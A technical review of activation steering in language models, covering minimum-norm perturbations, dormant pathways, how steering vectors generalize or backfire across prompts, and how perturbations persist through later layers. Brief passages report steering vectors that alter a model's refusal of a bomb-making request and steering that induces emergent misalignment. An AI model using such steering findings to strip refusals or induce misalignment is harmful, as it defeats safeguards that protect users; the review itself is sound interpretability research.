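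They used the difference between two other activations instead. On about 2 million tokens, this baseline had a smaller effect than the old one, and the effect was almost the same whether the two activations were real or artificial. Both kinds still had more effect than directions chosen uniformly at random. Sparse autoencoder directions also had more effect than uniformly random ones, but whether they had more effect than the new baseline depended on the autoencoder. Much of the apparent sensitivity to concepts may therefore be sensitivity to directions in which activations normally vary.

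A result from Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, seems to conflict with this. From layer 3 of GPT-2 onward, the prediction loss was steeper along differences between real activations than along random directions, including random directions with matching covariance. But Olmo and colleagues measured the slope at the starting activation, while Lee and Heimersheim measured the change in output after a push of a given length.

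Olmo and colleagues also found that a perturbation's norm was only weakly correlated with its effect on the loss. Perturbations of the same norm could differ in effect by as much as a factor of 1,000, depending on their direction. The gradient predicted the effect better than the norm did, especially for small perturbations and at later layers.

They used this to train a sparse autoencoder that favors directions with a strong predicted effect on the loss. When used for steering, its directions raised the probability of their associated tokens by more than five times as much, on average, as a comparable autoencoder's directions did, and they raised other tokens' probabilities less. Most of the improvement came from having fewer directions with no effect, and the strongest directions of the two autoencoders were about equally strong. This is good evidence that taking sensitivity into account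 can help. But their method also required the directions to reconstruct natural activations, which the minimum-norm rule does not.

### What happens when researchers search for sensitive directions?

MELBO comes close to searching for high gain with no other requirement. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add a vector $\theta$ at an early layer and train it to change a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, the method solves

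$$\max_{\theta} \sum_t \lVert Z_t(\theta) - Z_t(0) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \theta \rVert = R$$

where $Z_t(\theta)$ is the later layer's activation at token $t$. The minimum-norm rule fixes an effect and looks for the shortest perturbation, while MELBO fixes the length and looks for the largest effect. Nobody tells it which behavior to look for.

This sometimes produces neither gibberish nor quirks of the training prompt, which suggests that not all high-gain directions are fragile. A vector trained on one arithmetic problem raised a small model's accuracy on other problems of the same type from 11% to 63%, apparently by making it reason step by step. Another vector, trained on a request for bomb-making instructions, made the model answer both that request and a question about taming a cat as if the conversation were about the game Minecraft.

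These vectors are a minority. Of 32 vectors trained on the bomb prompt in a 14-billion-parameter model, Mack and Turner singled out four as interesting, and most of the rest only reworded the model's refusal. A week-long replication on Llama 3.2 1B, *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, trained 128 vectors and found several that matched recognizable features. In both cases, people picked out the good vectors by reading the outputs. The results show that searching for gain can find concepts, but a user who takes the highest-gain vector without checking it will often get something else.

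The useful vectors have an intermediate length $R$, because shorter ones do nothing and longer ones produce gibberish. Random vectors of the same length mostly produced rewordings of the unsteered text. For an infinitesimal perturbation, the best directions are the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian between the two layers. Mack tried the equivalent of these vectors on a 1.8-billion-parameter model and found nothing interesting at any length.

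*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026) later found the opposite, with these singular vectors steering almost as well as MELBO and both methods beating contrastive activation addition on a set of AI-risk evaluations. The two results concern mathematically the same kind of direction, so they probably differ because of the model, the prompts or the layers. The newer result is more systematic and makes it hard to argue that high-gain directions are usually useless.

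A vector that reliably produces a behavior may still not be the direction the model uses for it. A 2024 post, *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, describes hundreds of orthogonal vectors that all make a model write code. If the readout for writing code were linear, 800 such vectors with equal gain could each have at most $1/\sqrt{800}$, or about 4%, of the gain of the best direction, so each would have to be at least 28 times as long as the shortest perturbation with the same effect. Either these vectors are far from minimal or the response is strongly nonlinear, and in both cases the behavior alone doesn't identify a single direction for the concept.

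### Pathways the model doesn't normally use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a more specific reason to distrust sensitive directions. It studies activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on one input while replacing part of an activation with its value from another input. Even if the output changes to match the second input, the replaced part may not carry the relevant information.

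They showed how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the hidden activation $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, though changing it would change the output, so they call it dormant. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

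Suppose we patch the activation for $x = 1$ from $x = 3$ along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The activation changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(2, 1, 1)$ and the output changes from 1 to 3. The patch appears completely successful, even though it leaves the third unit, which carries the signal, unchanged. The difference in the first unit between the two inputs has moved the dormant second unit from 0 to 1.

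The minimum-norm rule also favors the dormant unit here, simply because its gain is twice that of the third unit. Each of these perturbations raises the output by 2:

| Perturbation | Value | Norm | Share of the effect through the dormant unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | (0, 0.8, 0.4) | 0.89 | 80% |
| Misleading patch | (1, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 100% |
| Signal unit only | (0, 0, 2) | 2.00 | 0% |
| The change the input itself makes | (2, 0, 2) | 2.83 | 0% |

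The shortest perturbation is less than a third as long as the natural change and gets most of its effect through a pathway the network never uses. The rule does not discourage this, so a high-gain unit is as good a target as any other even if it is inactive on natural inputs.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John then hands something to someone. The right answer is Mary, the name that has appeared only once. The researchers trained a direction in the hidden activations of one MLP to make the model act as if the names came in the other order. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. Patching the entire MLP activation instead strengthened that preference by 8%.

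They then removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the MLP's output, and the effect fell to 13.5%. If the direction had carried real information about name order, removing a part that can't affect the rest of the model should have made little difference.

The results were more reassuring in the residual stream, where most steering takes place. A trained direction there removed 140.7% of the preference (above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name), and 127.5% remained under the same kind of test. Makelov and colleagues also tried the gradient of the attention scores that decide which name the model copies. This gradient shifts attention most per unit of norm, so it is the minimum-norm direction for that readout. It removed 111.5% of the preference, and they judged it highly faithful to the model's computation. A high-gain direction can therefore be faithful when the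 readout comes from a mechanism the model uses.

Wu and colleagues challenged the dormant-pathway account of the MLP result in a 2024 reply. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the three-unit network depend on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the hidden layer makes the misleading direction the faithful one. They argue that this objection doesn't apply to GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model. Whichever account is right, a trained direction had a much larger effect than the whole activation containing it.

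### When part of an activation does more than the whole

This is common. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain it in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Suppose two inputs produce activations that differ by $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is split into orthogonal parts, the effect of patching in all of it is, to first order, the sum of the effects of patching in each part alone. So one part can have a larger effect than all of $\Delta$ only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

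Suppose two inputs' activations differ by $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and the readout gradient is $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole activation raises the readout by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ raises it by 1.207, because this also moves the second entry by 0.354, even though the two inputs don't differ in that entry. If the gradient were $(0, 1)$, patching the whole activation would have no effect, but patching along the halfway direction would still raise the readout by 0.5. Tanyel and Ayvaz identify this as the dormant-pathway effect of Makelov and colleagues.

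The minimum-norm rule goes past the halfway point and pushes along $w$ itself. To raise the readout by 1, it adds $(0.5, 0.5)$, so half of its effect comes from the entry that the inputs don't change.

In a real model the angle between $\Delta$ and $w$ can be large. Tanyel and Ayvaz derive that the best single direction exceeds the whole activation by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

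where $\theta$ is that angle. For movie reviews in Qwen2.5 0.5B, they predict a factor of 3.14 at the last activation before the output, and a direction trained in the usual way reached 3.0. The prediction implies an angle of about 79°. The shortest perturbation that matches the natural effect on this readout would then be only about a fifth as long as the average natural change, and nearly at right angles to it.

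That doesn't make the shortest perturbation fragile at this point in the model. Only a normalization and a matrix multiplication follow, so the gradient captures almost exactly what the output depends on. At earlier layers, the gradient varies more between prompts and there are more unused pathways. At most sites there, replacing the activation only along a trained direction had a larger effect than replacing all of it, even at some sites where replacing all of it had no significant effect. Most of this came from changes in what later layers attended to.

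The choice of objective explains most of the excess. The usual objective keeps improving as the direction makes the new answer more probable. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used a squared error that targeted the natural change's effect, the trained direction's effect at the last activation came close to that target across fourteen models. A fixed target only partly solves the problem for the minimum-norm rule. The rule already has one, so it won't overshoot in a linear model, but it still chooses the direction by gain.

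A readout can also improve without the behavior improving. LiSeCo brought its probes' toxicity scores into the allowed range every time, yet some of the text was still toxic. Tanyel and Ayvaz also cite Bao and colleagues (2026), who argue that steering methods tend to overfit when they maximize the probability of a desired answer. Bao and colleagues match the whole distribution of outputs instead.

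### Exact outputs from vanishing perturbations

In *Exact Output Steering with Vanishing Controls in Weighted Shift Dynamics*, published in November 2026, Puig (2026) presents a theorem about an extreme case of the separation between output and state in abstract linear systems. The system repeatedly applies the same matrix to its state. The controller may perturb the state only once, at the start, and only in coordinates that the output doesn't show. Puig asks whether the controller can hit any target output exactly with a perturbation that shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows.

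A system with two numbers shows how this is possible. Each step swaps the numbers and doubles both, and the output is the first number. Start from $(1, 0)$, choose a target output of 3, and perturb only the second number. After an odd number of steps $n$, a perturbation of $3/2^n$ gives an output of exactly 3:

| Steps | Perturbation | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | (3, 2) |
| 5 | 0.094 | (3, 32) |
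| 9 | 0.006 | (3, 512) |

The perturbation becomes negligible and the output is perfect, but the full state moves further and further from $(3, 0)$. Puig proves that this happens for every nonzero starting output in both families of systems studied.

For systems like this one, which move each number to the next position and rescale it, Puig also proves when vanishing perturbations are enough. A full cycle must enlarge the state, and at some point in the cycle the original output must be entirely out of view while the perturbed coordinates can produce any output. Expansion alone isn't enough. In another of Puig's examples, each step doubles the state and rotates it by 60°, but canceling the starting output always takes a perturbation 58% as large as that output.

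The theorem shows that even when a perturbation is tiny and the output is exact, the rest of the state can be arbitrarily far from where one wanted it. It doesn't prove that tiny perturbations damage the rest of the state. In the two-number example, the unperturbed state after nine steps is $(0, 512)$. The perturbation changes the first number to 3 and leaves the second alone, so all of the growth in the second number comes from the system itself.

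The theorem also has little direct bearing on language models, which have a few dozen different, nonlinear layers and normalize activations along the way. No layer repeats indefinitely, so there is no limit in which the required perturbation goes to zero. But the theorem's perturbations can shrink because later steps amplify them, and the minimum-energy plan for steering over several layers relies on the same amplification.

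### How to tell a concept from a fragile direction

The most informative check is probably to compare the perturbation with a natural difference in activations. A researcher can take two prompts that differ in the concept and replace the whole activation for one with the activation for the other. If this swap has little effect but the steering direction has a large one, the direction is probably working through a pathway that the model doesn't use for this purpose at that layer. The swap needs no training, so it avoids the bias of an objective that rewards large effects.

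It is also useful to measure how much natural activations vary along the direction, as Makelov and colleagues did for the two parts of their direction. The dormant unit in the three-unit network never varies, so any push on it is unnatural. The examples have to include the concept, because a direction for a rare concept will look dormant in ordinary text.

The baseline for a steering vector should be the difference between two unrelated activations, scaled to the same norm. The GPT-2 studies showed that uniformly random vectors are too weak a baseline. If a contrastive vector does no better than the activation difference, its effect may come from natural variation in general. Mixing the direction with others and estimating the exponent adds some information, but an exponent above 2 isn't conclusive because some high-exponent directions don't behave like features.

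Checking the perturbation with a second readout that wasn't used to choose it protects against quirks of the original readout. For toxicity, the second readout could be a probe trained on different examples or, better, a judgment of the generated text. If the original probe's score changes and the second readout doesn't, the perturbation has exploited the original probe.

These checks can disagree, and which one matters most depends on the purpose. Someone studying how a model represents refusal should reject a direction that works through a dormant pathway, but the same direction may be acceptable to someone who only wants the model to refuse, as long as it still works on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

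## Do small perturbations carry over to new prompts and tasks?

The shortest perturbation for one prompt can easily fail on another, because the gradient that defines it changes from prompt to prompt. The shortest perturbation that works for a set of prompts is usually a different vector, and there is a good argument that it will also work on similar prompts outside the set.

### One vector for many prompts

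Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the readout with respect to the steered activation on prompt $i$. To first order, adding $\delta$ changes the readout by $g_i \cdot \delta$. If the readout has to rise by at least $\rho$ on each of $n$ prompts, the minimum-norm rule becomes

$$\min_\delta \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i \cdot \delta \ge \rho \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

As an illustration, take two prompts with gradients $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, each needing a rise of 1.

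| Perturbation | Value | Length | Effect on first prompt | Effect on second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest for the first prompt | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.45 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Shortest for the second prompt | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Shortest with an average effect of 1 | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.89 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Shortest that works for both | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average gradient, scaled up until both reach 1 | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 4 | 1 |

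Each single-prompt solution moves the other prompt's readout in the wrong direction, because increasing the first entry of the activation raises the readout on one prompt and lowers it on the other. The shared solution does not change that entry.

A support vector machine, or maximum-margin classifier, solves the same problem. It finds the boundary that keeps points on their correct sides and maximizes the distance to the nearest point, called the margin. Here the points are the gradients, and the boundary is a plane through the origin with every gradient on the same side. The margin equals $\rho / \lVert \delta \rVert$, so the shortest $\delta$ gives the widest margin.

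A perturbation with a wide margin can still work when the gradient changes. If a new prompt's gradient differs from one in the set by a vector of length $r$, the effect on the new prompt is at least $\rho - r\lVert \delta \rVert$. With $r = 0.5$, the shared solution $(0, 1)$ still raises the readout by at least 0.5, while the longer vector $(1, 2)$ could lower it by 0.12.

There is also a classical bound for maximum-margin classifiers. If no gradient is longer than $R$ and new prompts come from the same source as the old ones, the expected share of new prompts that $\delta$ pushes the wrong way is at most about

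$$\frac{R^2 \lVert \delta \rVert^2}{\rho^2\, n}$$

In the example, $R^2$ is 5. If $(0, 1)$ were still the shortest solution for 500 prompts with gradients no longer than these, the bound would be 1%. The number of entries in the activation doesn't appear in the formula, which is encouraging because activations can have thousands of entries.

The bound also helps to tell whether a shared vector reflects something the prompts have in common. With 4,096 numbers to adjust, a solution exists for almost any set of up to 4,096 gradients, even unrelated ones. But if $n$ equally long gradients are all at right angles to each other, the solution is $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the solution for one prompt, and the bound is 100%. So if the vector for 100 prompts with equally long gradients has to be ten times as long as the vector for one, it probably just combines 100 separate fixes, whereas if it is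 barely longer, the prompts share a direction.

There is a case for choosing the shortest vector that works on the whole training set. The argument assumes that effects are roughly linear and that new prompts resemble the training prompts. It concerns only the readout, so it doesn't show that the rest of the output will be preserved. It also requires that such a vector exist, and none does if two training prompts have opposite gradients.

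Most steering vectors in use are differences of means rather than solutions to this problem, and their construction doesn't require an effect on every prompt. Disagreement between examples makes a difference of means shorter, whereas it makes a solution to the shared problem longer. Suppose each pair of activations differs by a vector of length 1, and the average cosine between these differences is 0.25. With many pairs, their mean has a length of about 0.5, because much of each difference cancels out. A short difference of means may therefore be a sign that the examples disagree, even though a short solution to the shared problem is a good sign.

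### How often does a shared vector backfire?

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report how much a steering vector's effect varies between inputs. They built a difference-of-means vector for each of 40 datasets of two-choice questions, using Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each test question, they subtracted the score of the other answer from the score of the answer that shows the behavior, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The slope of this difference against steering strength measures how well the vector steers the model on that question.

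Slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets they were negative for almost half of the questions, so the vector made the intended answer less likely. Some of the variation came from the answer format. Depending on the dataset, some vectors worked better when the intended answer was labeled "A" and others when it was labeled "B", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training data.

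They also tested the vectors after adding instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Steering tended to work well with the instructions on the same datasets where it worked well without them, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The effect was weaker on average with the instructions, especially for Qwen. Vectors carried over slightly better between prompts where the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model toward something it doesn't already do.

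Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues repeated the measurement in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), using Llama 2 7B and 36 datasets of the same kinds, with 250 training and 500 test questions for each. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. They tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, and none was clearly best. Vectors trained on the same questions with different prompt styles had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 but performed about equally well.

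Reliability depended more on how well the examples agreed. The vector had a larger average effect and backfired less often when the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions. The shared-vector argument suggests a similar result, but it concerns agreement between gradients. Two prompts can have similar activation differences even if later layers use them differently. Braun (2025) extends this work in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and concludes that adding one fixed vector is often too simple to capture how the model represents a behavior.

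These studies tested older models on multiple-choice questions. The problem persists in somewhat newer models, and Azizi and colleagues attribute it to the small part of a steering vector that lies in sharply curved directions. The effect of a push along this part depends heavily on how later layers respond to the particular input.

When Azizi and colleagues steered along this part alone, the model favored the wrong token on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer. They measured the gap between the two tokens' probabilities under steering, so these percentages may include inputs where the unsteered model already favored the wrong token. Removing this part improved open-ended text in all 25 conditions they tried, across three models and three tasks. The removal barely shortens the vector, so the improvement must come almost entirely from the change in direction.

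### What makes a concept easy to steer with one vector?

Some apparent failures may come from steering at the wrong layer or strength. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that a useful vector often exists but takes many attempts to find. Rank-1 steering means steering with a single vector. They studied 20 concepts, such as apathy or a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

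"Cheap" in the title refers to the number of combinations of layer and strength that the search tries, not the length of the perturbation. Each trial requires generating text and having another model score it. The measure of difficulty is the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score found in that search. A concept could need few trials and still need a long vector. It could also need few trials because even its best score is poor and the search reaches that score quickly.

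They predict which layer to steer from activations alone. For each concept, they use five pairs of contrasting prompts and 100 questions to get 500 activation differences per layer, then compute the average cosine similarity between those differences. Steering tends to work better at layers where this average is higher. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest averages cut the average number of trials from 13.7 to 8.2 and hardly changed the final score overall. However, it noticeably lowered the score for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points on a 100-point scale.

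To explain why some concepts stay difficult, they define *granularity*:

$$\text{granularity} = \frac{\text{average cosine between differences for the same question}}{\text{average cosine between all differences}}$$

Suppose the cosines average 0.6 for the same question and 0.3 overall, which gives a granularity of 2. The five prompt pairs then give fairly similar directions for the concept on any given question, but the direction changes from one question to the next. If the similarity is low even for a single question, the prompts are a more likely cause, and rewriting or filtering them may help.

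Concepts with higher granularity took more trials (a correlation of 0.44) and had lower best scores (−0.46). Each correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, so granularity is a weak predictor of both. But the lower best scores suggest that more searching doesn't fully make up for a direction that rotates. Robertson and colleagues are probably right that using a fixed layer understates how well steering works, and Braun is probably right that some behaviors don't have one good direction. Robertson and colleagues also give each intervention a single score, so a vector with a high score could still have the opposite effect on some questions.

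### Does the location carry over, or the whole intervention?

Zhang separates two things that could transfer: the choice of where in the model to intervene, and the complete intervention with its directions and strengths. The experiments are part of an evaluation along six axes:

- how close the intervention gets to its target
- whether the opposite push restores the original behavior
- whether the effect grows steadily with strength
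- whether adjusting the strength by feedback can hit a series of targets
- how much unrelated outputs change
- whether the intervention works on new prompts

In one test on Qwen3 4B, Zhang chose a few sites using one set of multiple-choice questions and then tried them on others. The intervention achieved about 99% of the intended change when Zhang kept only the sites and refitted the strengths to the new questions, but about 2% when Zhang changed nothing.

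The 99% is less impressive because the refitted version used the new questions' own targets and took its directions from their activation differences. The comparison also changes the directions and strengths together, so we can't tell which of them failed to carry over. Other experiments come closer to isolating the direction by keeping the sites and fitted strengths the same and comparing directions from each new pair of prompts with directions averaged over the training pairs. The table gives the results for Coverage-Driver, one of Zhang's methods for choosing sites.

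| Test | Direction from each new pair | Average training direction |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: runs that came close enough to the target | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Humanities questions: targets hit with feedback | 46 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Science questions: targets hit with feedback | 47 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Sentiment: runs that came close enough to the target | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Refusal: runs that came close enough to the target | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

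The feedback rows show most clearly that the average direction didn't fit the new questions. The controller could apply that direction at any strength, yet it hit few targets. Six of the humanities targets and three of the science targets were already within tolerance before any steering. On science questions, a stronger push along the average direction raised the readout in four of the eight runs and lowered it in the other four.

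The task probably explains much of this. Each pair of prompts swaps the correct option with a wrong one, so the useful direction might favor A over C on one question and D over B on the next. Averaging these directions leaves little that is useful for either question.

Sentiment has a more natural shared direction, and the average training direction produced about 94% of the intended change in its mean readout. But the results varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 53 points), and none of the eight runs came close enough to the targets for individual prompts. The third row of the two-prompt example shows how the mean can be on target when individual prompts are not, since effects of 1.6 and 0.4 average to 1. Refusal moved consistently in one direction as strength increased in every run, but never reached its target at the fitted strength.

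These experiments don't test whether low energy helps an intervention carry over to new prompts and tasks. Zhang's least-energy formula covers only the prompts used to fit it, and the multiple-choice and refusal experiments set no separate limit on energy. The interventions that reached their multiple-choice targets also changed unrelated outputs a lot. Their average KL divergence was above 0.1, while Zhang's threshold was 0.001.

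### New datasets, formats and labels

Steering against toxicity carries over much better. Skifstad and colleagues took A-LQR's steering directions from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of toxic prompts, and applied them to comments from another collection, Jigsaw. The share of toxic outputs fell from 7.2% to 0.24% in Llama 3 8B and from 3.4% to zero in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen2.5 3B it fell tenfold, from 5.9% to 0.58%, compared with 28-fold on RealToxicityPrompts. Perplexity rose moderately, for example from 17.2 to 19.5 in Gemma 2 9B.

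A-LQR pushes in a fixed direction at each layer, so these two datasets must largely share their toxicity directions. The test compares A-LQR only with the unsteered model. An ordinary toxicity vector might have carried over just as well, so the result isn't evidence that A-LQR's penalty on large pushes helped.

Whether a vector seems to carry over can depend more on the test dataset than on the training dataset. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) concerns vectors that make models more likely to acknowledge a hint in the prompt when they explain their reasoning. In Qwen 3.5 9B, steering worked consistently only on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where vectors trained on any of the datasets worked. In Gemma 3 12B, one vector carried over to other datasets even though it pointed in a different direction from the vectors trained on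 them. Similar directions are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer, although similarity was a useful predictor in the study by Braun and colleagues.

A large training set doesn't guarantee transfer to a new format either. *Beyond Owls* (2026) optimized one vector on 48,000 examples of a task in which the model predicts a numerical function of four integers. The vector worked on new integers from the same range, but failed on the same integers written as English words. The classical bound doesn't cover this case, because the reworded prompts no longer come from the same source as the training examples.

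*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a similar failure with function vectors, which are meant to make a model perform a particular task. The researchers kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not change to match. The vectors may have been promoting particular outputs instead of the task.

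They also compared the function vector with four other vectors of the same length. In Llama, the function vector had a normalized effect of 0.82, and the others had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the function vector had an effect of 0.54, but three of the others had larger effects, between 0.61 and 0.67, and only a random vector had a much smaller one, at 0.18. So a vector can have the intended effect in Qwen without being specific to the task. All of these vectors were much longer than the models' natural activation changes, so the results may not apply to small perturbations.

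Steering can also carry over to new prompts in unwanted ways. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering vectors can cause it too. In Qwen3.5 27B, the misalignment was worst at a moderate steering strength and decreased at higher strengths only because the text became incoherent. Weaker steering also caused less misalignment, but the researchers didn't hold the intended effect fixed, so that effect may have been weaker too.

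### How much can one example teach?

With a single training prompt, the shared problem reduces to the ordinary minimum-norm rule and the classical bound is always 100%, so neither guarantees that a vector from one example will work on another. Such vectors can still work on other examples, as with Mack and Turner's arithmetic vector, which came from one problem, and Turner and colleagues' wedding vector, which came from a single pair of prompts.

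Braun and colleagues found that difference-of-means vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely with the choice of examples. With 200 to 500 examples, the choice barely mattered, and the cosine between vectors was above 0.99. Reproducible vectors can still backfire, since the ones that failed on a third of questions were each built from 250 examples.

Gradient descent can produce different vectors from the same data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes vectors that teach a model what a codename stands for, such as "City 12345" for London. Training runs that differed only in their random seed produced vectors with low cosine similarity. Subtracting the codename's activation from the real name's gives a more obvious vector, which also worked well when added at an early layer but differed from the trained ones.

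If effects are linear and several different vectors meet the same requirements, at most one of them can be the shortest possible. Their average also meets those requirements and is shorter than the longest vector. For example, the average of five equally long vectors at right angles to each other is 45% as long as each one. Comparing such an average with the original vectors on new prompts would take little compute and would test whether shorter vectors work better.

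The direct test would be to vary the length of a perturbation while holding its effect on the training prompts fixed, then measure its effect on new prompts. None of these studies does this. Azizi and colleagues come close, but they change the perturbation's direction and leave its length almost the same.

A more controlled version would start from the shortest shared vector and add a vector $w$ at right angles to every training gradient. To first order, adding $w$ lengthens the perturbation without changing its effect on any training prompt. On a new prompt with gradient $g$, it changes the effect by $g \cdot w$. If $w$ is random, this change is as likely to help as to hurt, so the longer perturbation's effect should vary more across new prompts but be no worse on average.

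A well-chosen $w$ could do better than that. Suppose the activations in the two-prompt example have a third entry that doesn't affect the readout on either prompt. The shortest shared vector is then $(0, 1, 0)$. On a new prompt with gradient $(0, 0.2, 1)$, it raises the readout by only 0.2, while the longer vector $(0, 1, 1)$ raises it by 1.2. If the gradient were $(0, 0.2, -1)$, the longer vector would lower the readout by 0.8. The training gradients are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to predict which will occur, but natural examples of the concept might help. If the third entry reliably rises with the concept, the longer vector may well be the better choice.

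## Does a minimal perturbation last as later layers and tokens act on it?

A perturbation that only just reaches its target often doesn't last. A somewhat larger one can last much longer, sometimes for a whole answer, because later layers and the model's own text may reinforce it.

A steered readout can drift across layers, tokens and conversation turns. After steering alters an activation, attention and the MLPs in later layers keep changing it. Each new token has its own activations, which depend on the steered ones through attention and through the text the model has already written. In a conversation, the user's replies also enter the context. A method that corrects drift across layers may not correct drift over a long answer or conversation.

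### Why stopping at the threshold is risky

The minimum-norm rule moves a readout only as far as its threshold, so if later layers add noise that is equally likely to raise or lower the readout, it ends up on the wrong side half the time.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Aiming $1.64\sigma$ beyond the threshold then succeeds 95% of the time and lengthens the perturbation by $1.64\sigma / \lVert v \rVert$, where $v$ is the readout vector. If 16 layers each add independent noise of this size, the combined standard deviation is $4\sigma$, so 95% success requires a margin of about $6.6\sigma$. If the noise is instead independent across 100 tokens, with standard deviation $\sigma$ at each, a margin of about $3.3\sigma$ keeps the readout past the threshold at every token with 95% probability.

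*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) tests two rules that can move a token's readout $\rho$ past a threshold $\beta$. Both leave the token alone if its readout is already above $\beta$. Otherwise, Steer-to-Target-Projection moves the readout to a fixed target, set at the average readout for the desired behavior plus a chosen number of standard deviations. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection adds $2\alpha(\beta - \rho)$ to the readout. At $\alpha = 0.5$ this is the minimum-norm rule, and at $\alpha = 1$ it reflects the readout across the threshold.

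Reflection gives each activation a margin equal to its original shortfall. With $\sigma = 1$, an activation that starts 3 below the threshold almost always stays above it after reflection. One that starts 0.5 below stays above only 69% of the time, so the activations that start closest to the threshold are the most likely to fall back below it. A fixed target avoids this problem by giving every activation the same margin.

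Herbster and colleagues tried these rules on Llama 3.3 70B, using system prompts that told the model to be dishonest or dismissive. Steering raised honesty to between 62 and 77 on a 100-point scale, and compassion to between 71 and 78. It worked best around the 26th and 29th of 80 layers, so the effect lasted through about 50 more layers. Adding a fixed vector to every token also largely restored both traits, so these scores don't show how much a margin helps. The two selective rules preserved general capabilities better than the fixed vector did.

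### How later layers pull activations into basins

Later layers can also change an activation in a consistent direction. For example, repeating the nearly linear layer from earlier, $g(x) = 0.8x + 0.2(3x^2 - 2x^3)$, moves values below 0.5 toward 0 and values above 0.5 toward 1.

| Value after steering | Value after 30 more layers |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.55 | 0.95 |

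If the value starts at 0.2, a push of 0.25 has almost no lasting effect, but after a push of 0.35 the value ends at 0.95 without further steering.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* looks for regions like these in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers draw a circle through an activation $x$, centered on the origin:

$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x \rVert\,(\hat x \cos\theta + u \sin\theta)$$

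Here $\hat x$ is $x$ scaled to length 1, and $u$ is a direction at right angles to it, so every point on the circle has the same norm as $x$. The researchers pass these points through several layers and measure how fast the output moves as $\theta$ changes. Where this speed is low, the layers bring neighboring points closer together, relative to the rest of the circle. A basin is a stretch of low speed with peaks on either side, similar to the activation plateaus other researchers found by measuring outputs.

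A peak in speed usually separated two natural activations on a circle through both. Artificial activations with similar statistics tended to share one basin instead. Peak height distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to above 0.99 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The evidence that later layers pull altered activations back is less direct. Natural activations generally grow in norm from layer to layer. When the researchers inserted artificial activations, many layers shrank them, but after more layers their growth approached the natural rate. The researchers infer that the activations had moved into a more natural region. This is reasonable, but growth rate doesn't measure how far an activation is from natural ones, and a normal rate doesn't imply a return to the original activation. A perturbation's effect can survive this kind of correction if the layers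 move the activation toward a different natural region.

Refusal seems to work this way in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Researchers usually steer refusal weakly at every token. In one experiment, researchers asked the model why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its response, but more strongly, so that the activation landed in the refusal basin. The model refused, and later activations tended to lie in the refusal basin without further steering. We can't tell from this illustrative case how often steering one token is enough.

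The researchers tested the idea quantitatively by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. For each activation, they searched along the steering direction for the point of lowest speed in a neighboring basin and set the steering strength to reach it. If the only other basin lay in the opposite direction, which often meant that the model was already writing Chinese, they didn't steer. They compared this method with a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia and with the best strength for each activation.

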